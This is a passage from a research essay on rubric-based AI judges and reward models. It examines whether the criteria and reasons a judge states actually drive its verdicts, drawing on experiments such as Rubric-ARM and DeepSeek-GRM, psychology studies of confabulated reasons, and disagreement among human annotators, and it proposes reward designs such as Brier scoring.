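Both models first imitate synthetic examples. Reinforcement learning then alternates between them:

1. The rubric writer stays fixed and writes one rubric for each prompt. The judge trains with GRPO on those rubrics, earning a reward for the right verdict and another for following the format, which includes an explanation under every criterion.
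2. The judge stays fixed. The rubric writer produces six rubrics for each prompt, the judge gives one verdict with each, and a rubric earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

Xu and colleagues ran this cycle three times, each time on a different part of the data. They trained the judge first because a weak judge gives the rubric writer a noisy signal. If a rubric leads to the right verdict with probability $p$, its reward has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the judge is guessing. Training the rubric writer first lowered average accuracy on ten tests from 74.8% to 72.4%. Almost three quarters of that drop came from a single test of following precise instructions, so training the judge first may help on a narrower range of tasks than the average suggests.

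The rubric writer's reward still depends only on verdicts, but the writer can't fit a rubric to a particular pair of answers. Suppose the same question comes with two pairs of answers, and the short answer deserves to win in one pair and the long answer in the other. The rubric writer can't ask for brevity for the first pair and thoroughness for the second, because its input is the same for both.

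The rubric writer can still learn criteria that fit the labels in general, such as demanding full coverage where annotators tend to prefer long answers. Li and colleagues make the related criticism that the rubric writer learns from whether the predicted preference is correct, not from human critiques.

A sound rubric also doesn't guarantee a sound judgment. Xu and colleagues give an example from Rubric-RM, an earlier system trained only by imitation. A user asked about the storage program Nextcloud and wanted exactly two paragraphs containing the terms "cloud storage" and "open-source". The rubric included both requirements. But the judge wrote that answer A had three paragraphs, when it had two, and on that basis chose answer B, which lacked "open-source". Rubric-ARM's format reward wouldn't prevent this error, because it checks only that an explanation is present.

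None of Xu and colleagues' ablations removes the rubric, and the closest comparison uses untrained models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% on the ten tests when it judged directly and 71.3% when it had rubrics from GPT-4.1 mini. Nearly half of the gain came from the same test of precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. A rubric probably helps there because it turns the user's requirements into a checklist. But the rubrics came from a second model, which may have understood some requests better than the judge did, so the comparison doesn't show how much a model gains from writing its own criteria.

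Rubric-ARM was also less sensitive than competing models to the order of the answers. Its accuracy varied by 1.3 points on average across six tests, compared with 4.6 and 6.2 points for the two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1. We would expect this if the order can't influence the criteria. Xu and colleagues credit shuffling the answers during training. That may be the main reason, since Rubric-RM varied by 2.5 points.

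### Criteria from outside

A person can also supply the criteria. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines a judge whose input includes a principle in ordinary language, such as a single requirement or several criteria in order of priority. The judge scores each answer by how well it follows that principle, and it should be able to apply principles absent from its training. In the sickle-cell example, a hospital could tell the judge to put completeness before accuracy or the reverse, and the hospital would then be responsible for the choice between A and B. The paper also introduces RABench, a benchmark that tests whether judges adapt to the principles they receive.

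Principles-Qwen32B was instead trained with a fixed set of principles that people had annotated. A judge tied to a fixed set can't invent a criterion to justify the answer it favours. It could still interpret a broad principle such as "be helpful" to suit either answer, so the wording of the principles matters as much as their source.

EnGRICH's rubrics start from human critiques and guide the judge only during training. Unlike with Rubric-ARM, this means nobody can change a verdict by correcting the rubric.

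### Does changing the criteria change the verdict?

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing this. They had GPT-4o write principles for two sets of pairs: Chat Hard, the difficult chat part of RewardBench, and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check. They kept the principles that had led GPT-4o to scores matching the labels, then gave them to other judges.

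| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | its own | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-GRM's | 78.1% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | none | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | its own | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-GRM | its own | 78.3% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM | filtered | 77.0% | 58.5% |

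The criteria do affect verdicts. When Gemma used the filtered principles instead of its own, its accuracy on Chat Hard rose by four points, so at least 18 of the 456 verdicts changed. The number may be much higher, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right offset each other in the accuracy score.

Liu and colleagues conclude that good principles lead to better judgments, but this is hard to establish because their filter used the labels of the test pairs. If the label favoured the shorter answer, a principle about conciseness was more likely to survive than one about detail. The filtered principles may therefore have leaked the labels to Gemma. DeepSeek-GRM's own principles are better evidence, because they raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about two points and Liu and colleagues describe no such filter for them. But DeepSeek-GRM wrote these principles after reading both answers,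 so they may have passed on its preference to GPT-4o. With them, GPT-4o scored almost the same as DeepSeek-GRM on Chat Hard.

In one of DeepSeek-GRM's failures, the verdict doesn't seem to follow from the judge's criteria. A user complains that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply are wrong. In the first answer, the assistant says it has no access to live prices and explains how to find them. The second answer gives a table of supposedly updated prices. The judge rates the second better on price accuracy (weighted 30%) and on updating the table (15%), and the first better on guidance (20%) and clarity (15%). It credits both with a risk warning and recommended sources (10% each). Its weights therefore favour the second answer by 45 to 35, but it scores the first 7 and the second 5.

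Liu and colleagues count this as an error because the label prefers the second answer, and they suggest that unbalanced weights may have contributed. But the weights favor the second answer, so they can't explain the verdict unless the judge thought the first answer's lead on guidance and clarity was much larger than the second's lead on the other criteria. The first answer may well be better, because it doesn't present guessed prices as fact. If so, the judge reached a good verdict that its stated criteria didn't support.

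Calculating the verdict from the judge's scores, as in the evidence-first protocol, would prevent such cases but wouldn't show whether the judge had chosen the weights to favour an answer it already preferred. Researchers could test for that by adapting Uhlmann and Cohen's design, pairing a short answer with a thorough one and attaching a note that credits one of them to an expert. If the judge gave more weight to brevity when the note was on the short answer, and more to thoroughness when it was on the thorough answer, it would be fitting its criteria to a preference. Nobody appears to have published this experiment with an AI judge, or one that reverses a judge's weights and counts how many verdicts change to match.

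### What fixed criteria miss

A judge can't anticipate everything when it writes criteria in advance. For example, two condolence messages might both be brief, kind and well written, but one adds that the death could have been prevented. Most readers would notice that at once, but a rubric written from the request alone might not cover it. If both messages meet every criterion, the rubric gives no reason to choose one over the other.

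Rubric-ARM's prompt makes this harder because it instructs the rubric writer to avoid anything specific to the topic, such as names, numbers and historical facts. For the question about Apollo 11, the rubric could require accuracy but could not include the fact that Collins stayed in orbit. The judge would still have to find that error on its own.

Xu and colleagues' comparison of untrained models is consistent with such a loss. The rubrics that greatly helped with precise instructions lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 89.6% to 79.6%. Chat requests often contain few explicit requirements, so a list of general criteria may distract the judge from an obvious difference between the answers. Nobody has tested that explanation. After training, Rubric-ARM scored 89.4% on the same questions.

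A judge could combine the two approaches by writing its rubric from the prompt and then adding criteria under a separate heading after reading the answers. A program could calculate the verdict with and without the added criteria. If the two verdicts differed, a person would only need to decide whether the added criteria were fair, for example whether a condolence message should avoid blaming anyone for the death.

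## Can a verdict about taste have correct reasons?

A verdict can have correct reasons when one answer has a fault that anyone can check, and often when people share a standard for judging the answers. When a preference is only a matter of liking, a judge can describe both answers truthfully, but there is no single correct reason for choosing between them. Methods that reward a judge for matching reference reasons treat these three kinds of preference alike. Most of these methods also rely on annotators knowing why they made their choices, and psychologists have found good grounds to doubt that people do.

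### Three kinds of preference

Suppose a user asks for a condolence note of at most 60 words to a colleague whose father has died. If note B has 85 words, a judge that praises it for keeping to the limit is wrong, and anyone can confirm this by counting the words.

Now suppose both notes are short enough, but B tells the colleague that she will "soon be back to her old self". No program can measure tact, but most readers would feel that the remark hurries her through her grief, and they could explain this to someone who had missed it. These readers share a standard, and applying it takes judgment. A reader who objected to any mention of the future would be applying it badly, while a close friend might reasonably take the remark as encouragement.

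Finally, suppose both notes are short and tactful. Note A recalls the father's garden, and note B offers plain sympathy. One reader prefers A because it mentions the garden, and another prefers B because they find plain words more sincere. Both readers describe the notes accurately, and neither has made a mistake.

Real preferences don't always fit one of these cases. In the "Tips" example from Wang and colleagues, who introduced rationale consistency, the annotators faulted answer A for going over 100 characters. Three of its four advertisements exceed that limit, but only if hashtags count. The user had written only "count limit 100", and if that meant words, the whole answer is within the limit. So even a fault that can be checked by counting may depend on how one reads the request.

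A rule can also turn a preference into a requirement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for the annotators whose critiques most of these methods use. Under these instructions, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter answer when two seem tied. "A is shorter" is then a correct reason under the rule, though a reader who enjoys detail needn't accept it.

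### Do people know why they chose?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly, virtually all of them denied that position had affected their choice.

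In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version were more irritated by his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. They claimed that these features had made them dislike him, but their dislike had affected how they saw the features. An annotator might similarly dislike an answer for its length and therefore find its tone annoying too.

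Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often infer their reasons from common ideas about what usually causes such a reaction. They gave 152 students a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on students' reported emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who first read the scene without the description predicted that it would have almost the same effect. People can therefore agree about a reason that had no influence on any of them.

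These studies don't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes, and they acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what we should expect introspection to reveal.

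Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people explaining choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and at most 26% including those they reported in an interview afterwards. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those for photographs the participants had actually chosen.

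Some of the explanations cited features that only the substituted face had, so those features can't have caused the choice. Others fitted only the original face, such as praise for a smile when the substituted face looked solemn, so at least some participants were still describing their original choice. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) found a similar effect with jams and teas, where people detected no more than a third of the secret swaps.

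Annotators are in a better position than these participants because they can look at both answers while they write, and nobody swaps the answers. The experiments show that people can give detailed reasons for a choice they didn't make, but they don't measure how often annotators do so. But the HelpSteer3 instructions do little to prevent it, since they require annotators to state first which response is better and by how much, and then explain this briefly. The instructions probably influence the reasons as well. Annotators mentioned length or detail in 38% of their justifications for code, compared with 31% for general tasks, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues think this is because the coding guidelines asked them to check for sufficient comments.

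Thinking about reasons seems to have changed students' preferences in one experiment. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences for brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a second study, of 243 students choosing between college courses, some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course. Both exercises moved students' choices away from expert opinion.

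Here the reasoning affected the verdicts, and by the experts' standard it made them worse. The same may have happened with small AI judges in the experiment where writing a critique first led to worse policies. But a student who enjoys a jam that the experts dislike hasn't obviously made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that changing an attitude after reflection isn't necessarily harmful, since the new attitude might be better informed. They suggest that the change can still have bad consequences, because people often form satisfactory preferences without analysing them.

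### When annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations that dataset developers usually combine into a single label. In MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of answers, annotators preferred different answers on 39% of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, the figure was 24%. These figures exclude pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

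The researchers then looked for the causes in samples of disputed pairs. The table shows the main ones, and a pair can have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty of the explanation | 10% | 10% |
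| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Most of these disputes come from what people want from an answer, but some involve errors, which one annotator may have missed or considered less serious. A disputed pair can therefore still have a correct reason. The researchers themselves agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement.)

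Agreement appears far higher in HelpSteer3, with a kappa of 0.890, but this is partly because of how its developers filtered the data. Three to five people scored each pair from −3 ("A is much better") to 3 ("B is much better"). When there were more than three scores, the developers kept the three that agreed most. For example, if five annotators gave −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the dataset would keep the first three scores, record that A is better, and omit the two people who preferred B. If the three scores kept differed by more than two points, the developers removed the pair, on the grounds that the task may be "overly subjective" or that annotators may have missed something important.

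HelpSteer2 gives some idea of the effect of such filtering. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a kappa of 0.878 for the filtered annotations, while *Diverging Preferences* reports 0.389 for the unfiltered ones. Filtering doesn't explain the whole difference, because the first figure comes from direct comparisons of two answers and the second from separate scores for each.

Wang and colleagues filtered the creative-writing test for rationale consistency in a similar way. They removed every pair on which the three annotators disagreed, which cut the test from 350 pairs to 207. The two fifths they removed probably included many of the pairs where taste mattered most.

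Annotators who agree on a verdict can give different reasons for it. In one HelpSteer3 example, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. All three annotators preferred the second response. One called it less subjective and more direct. The other two objected that the first response suggested, without evidence, that Geoffrey Howe had called himself "mesmerized". One of these two also found the first response's discussion of metaphor irrelevant.

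The annotators also pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 left this out of the reference list as extraneous. Douglas Hurd did serve in Thatcher's cabinet, and the user may well have meant him. A judge that criticised both responses for not suggesting him would have received no credit for a helpful point.

Wang and colleagues don't report how often one annotator's reasons match another's, so it is hard to interpret the finding that the strongest models recover about 40% of human reasons. Each reference list combines several people's reasons and has 4.4 on average. If each annotator contributed two, even an annotator who helped write the list would recover only about 45% of it. Models may therefore be much closer to human performance than they appear from the 40% figure. New annotators could settle this by judging the same pairs and listing as many reasons as the models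 do.

### Qualified critics and public reasons

David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) offers one reply to these doubts. Hume thought beauty exists in the observer's mind but denied that everyone's taste is equally good. His standard is the joint verdict of qualified critics, people with good sense and delicate perception who have practised, made many comparisons and freed themselves of prejudice.

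Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to illustrate delicate perception. Two men taste a wine and both say it is good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

Both men were right, though they gave different reasons. If one of them had written the reference, the other would have received nothing under an all-or-nothing reward for matching it.

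HelpSteer3 selected some annotators much as Hume might have wished, requiring a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for other languages. Such qualifications help people find faults. It is harder to decide who is qualified to judge a condolence note, and practised critics may share a prejudice that none of them notices. Hume thought that we could establish a critic's practice and fairness as matters of fact, but with questions of style there is often no independent evidence to show who was right.

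Hume also made an exception for differences of temperament and age. A man may love Ovid when he is young and prefer Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no point in arguing about such preferences. The choice between the garden and plain sympathy seems to be a difference of this kind.

A second reply accepts that people often don't know what caused their choices but denies that this makes their reasons worthless. An appeal court examines the grounds stated in a judge's published opinion, whatever first inclined the judge to one side. Likewise, "back to her old self" is tactless in a note to a grieving colleague, even if the annotator first disliked the note for its length and noticed the remark only later. The annotator's reason may be poor evidence of what caused the choice but still a good justification for it, and an AI judge can learn from it what is wrong with the note.

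This reply is convincing for reference rationales, but not for the AI judge's own. A judge that picks longer notes and then finds sound objections to the shorter ones would still train a policy to write long notes. On close pairs, either choice may also have sound justifications.

A justification is more credible if the judge would apply it to both answers. To test this, researchers could move the tactless remark from note B to note A and ask for a new judgment. If the judge criticised the remark in B but ignored it in A, it was probably using the objection only to support a choice it had already made.

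### Do strong models converge on the right reasons?

Lai and colleagues take the low spurious correctness of strong models as a sign that the logic behind good preference data is "sufficiently objective". On PPE-Preference, a collection of public votes, the thinking versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the decisive reasons in 6.9% and 8.7% of their correct verdicts, respectively.

This is some evidence for their view. If the reasons for a preference were arbitrary, we wouldn't expect these models to agree more than 90% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the references.

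But these percentages cover only the pairs on which a model's verdict matched the label. GPT-5 chose the same answer as the voters on 64.7% of the pairs and Claude on 68.7%, so each calculation leaves out roughly a third of the pairs. On those pairs, the voters may have had reasons that the models didn't recognise. The models converge with Gemini when they already agree about the winner, which is a much weaker result than converging on people's reasons.

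The comparison with HelpSteer3 further weakens the argument. GPT-5 missed the decisive reasons more often there (11.7%), as did Claude (12.5%) and both of the Gemini models tested, even though HelpSteer3's developers had removed the most disputed pairs, which should have made its reasons more objective. A likely explanation is that only the HelpSteer3 references drew on human comments, and the models agreed best when no person's reasons were involved. HelpSteer3 also has many programming and science questions, so the faults in its responses may be harder to find.

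Strong models may agree with one another because developers train them on much of the same text and towards similar ideas of a good answer. Students who hadn't read about the messy crib were also able to predict what those who had would claim. In both cases, the agreement may come from a shared theory of what usually matters. Gemini also graded the rationales, so its grades determined which differences in wording were too small to count.

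Lai and colleagues could test the argument by reversing the labels on a few hundred pairs and having Gemini and GPT-5 each explain, without seeing the other's explanation, why the losing answer was better. If their decisive reasons matched almost as often as before, their earlier agreement would mostly reflect a common way of defending choices. A much lower match rate would mean that the original reasons probably came from real differences between the answers.

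For now, the argument is most convincing for factual questions, where several models may find the same error. It gives little reason to think that a preference between two good condolence notes has one correct explanation.

### What a reward could demand

When a fault can be checked, the reward can depend on whether the judge's reasons are true and whether they mention the fault. If B has 85 words and the limit is 60, a judge should lose reward for claiming that B keeps to the limit, and also for picking A without mentioning B's length. A program can count the words, so the reward needn't depend on whether the annotators noticed. Where the request is ambiguous, as with the "Tips" advertisements, the judge should state its interpretation and get credit for any reasonable one.

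For shared standards, the reward should still penalise false claims, but it should accept more than one good rationale. One way is to keep the annotators' reasons separate instead of merging them. Let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be the reasons of $n$ annotators who chose the same answer and $m(c,h_j)$ the share of annotator $j$'s reasons that the judge's critique $c$ recovers. The reward could then use

$$q=\max_j\; m(c,h_j)$$

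In the wine story, a judge that tasted only iron would score 1, because it matched one of the two men completely. Against a merged list, it would score 0.5. This rule still gives no credit to a judge that finds a good reason nobody else mentioned, such as the point about Douglas Hurd. People or a model could then check whether an unmatched reason is true and relevant.

When a verdict only expresses a liking, training could reward the judge for describing the notes truthfully and reporting how divided readers are likely to be. Judges seldom express this kind of uncertainty unprompted. In *Diverging Preferences*, a language model acting as a judge named a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed, almost the same as on pairs where they agreed (73.1%).

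A standard formula called the Brier score rewards honest uncertainty. The judge states a probability $p$ that a reader will prefer A. The training program then picks one annotator at random and sets $z=1$ if that person preferred A and $z=0$ if not:

$$R=1-(p-z)^2$$

If a share $f$ of the annotators prefers A and the judge states a probability $p$ that A is preferred, the expected reward is $1-f(1-p)^2-(1-f)p^2$, which is highest when $p=f$. On a pair that splits people 60 to 40, a judge that states 60% earns 0.76 on average, while one that states 100% earns 0.60. The judge can't gain by hedging on every pair, because when everyone prefers A, stating 60% earns 0.84 and stating 100% earns 1.

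Zhang and colleagues got encouraging results with a related idea, though their reward models produce no written reasons. Their model predicts an answer's average score and how much people's scores will vary, rather than a single score. On MultiPref, it predicted individual annotators' preferences about as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at recognising disputed pairs but still far from reliable, ranking a disputed pair as more divisive than an agreed one 62% of the time, against 46% for the ordinary model. Such training also needs the individual annotations, including the dissenting ones that HelpSteer3's filter removes.

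Developers would also have to decide which kind of preference each pair expresses, and they can't rely on the level of agreement alone. Annotators may disagree because some of them missed an error, or agree because they all like long answers. It would be safer to check every pair for factual errors and failures to follow instructions first. Developers would then treat a disputed pair as a matter of taste only if they found no such problems and the annotators still disagreed after seeing one another's reasons.
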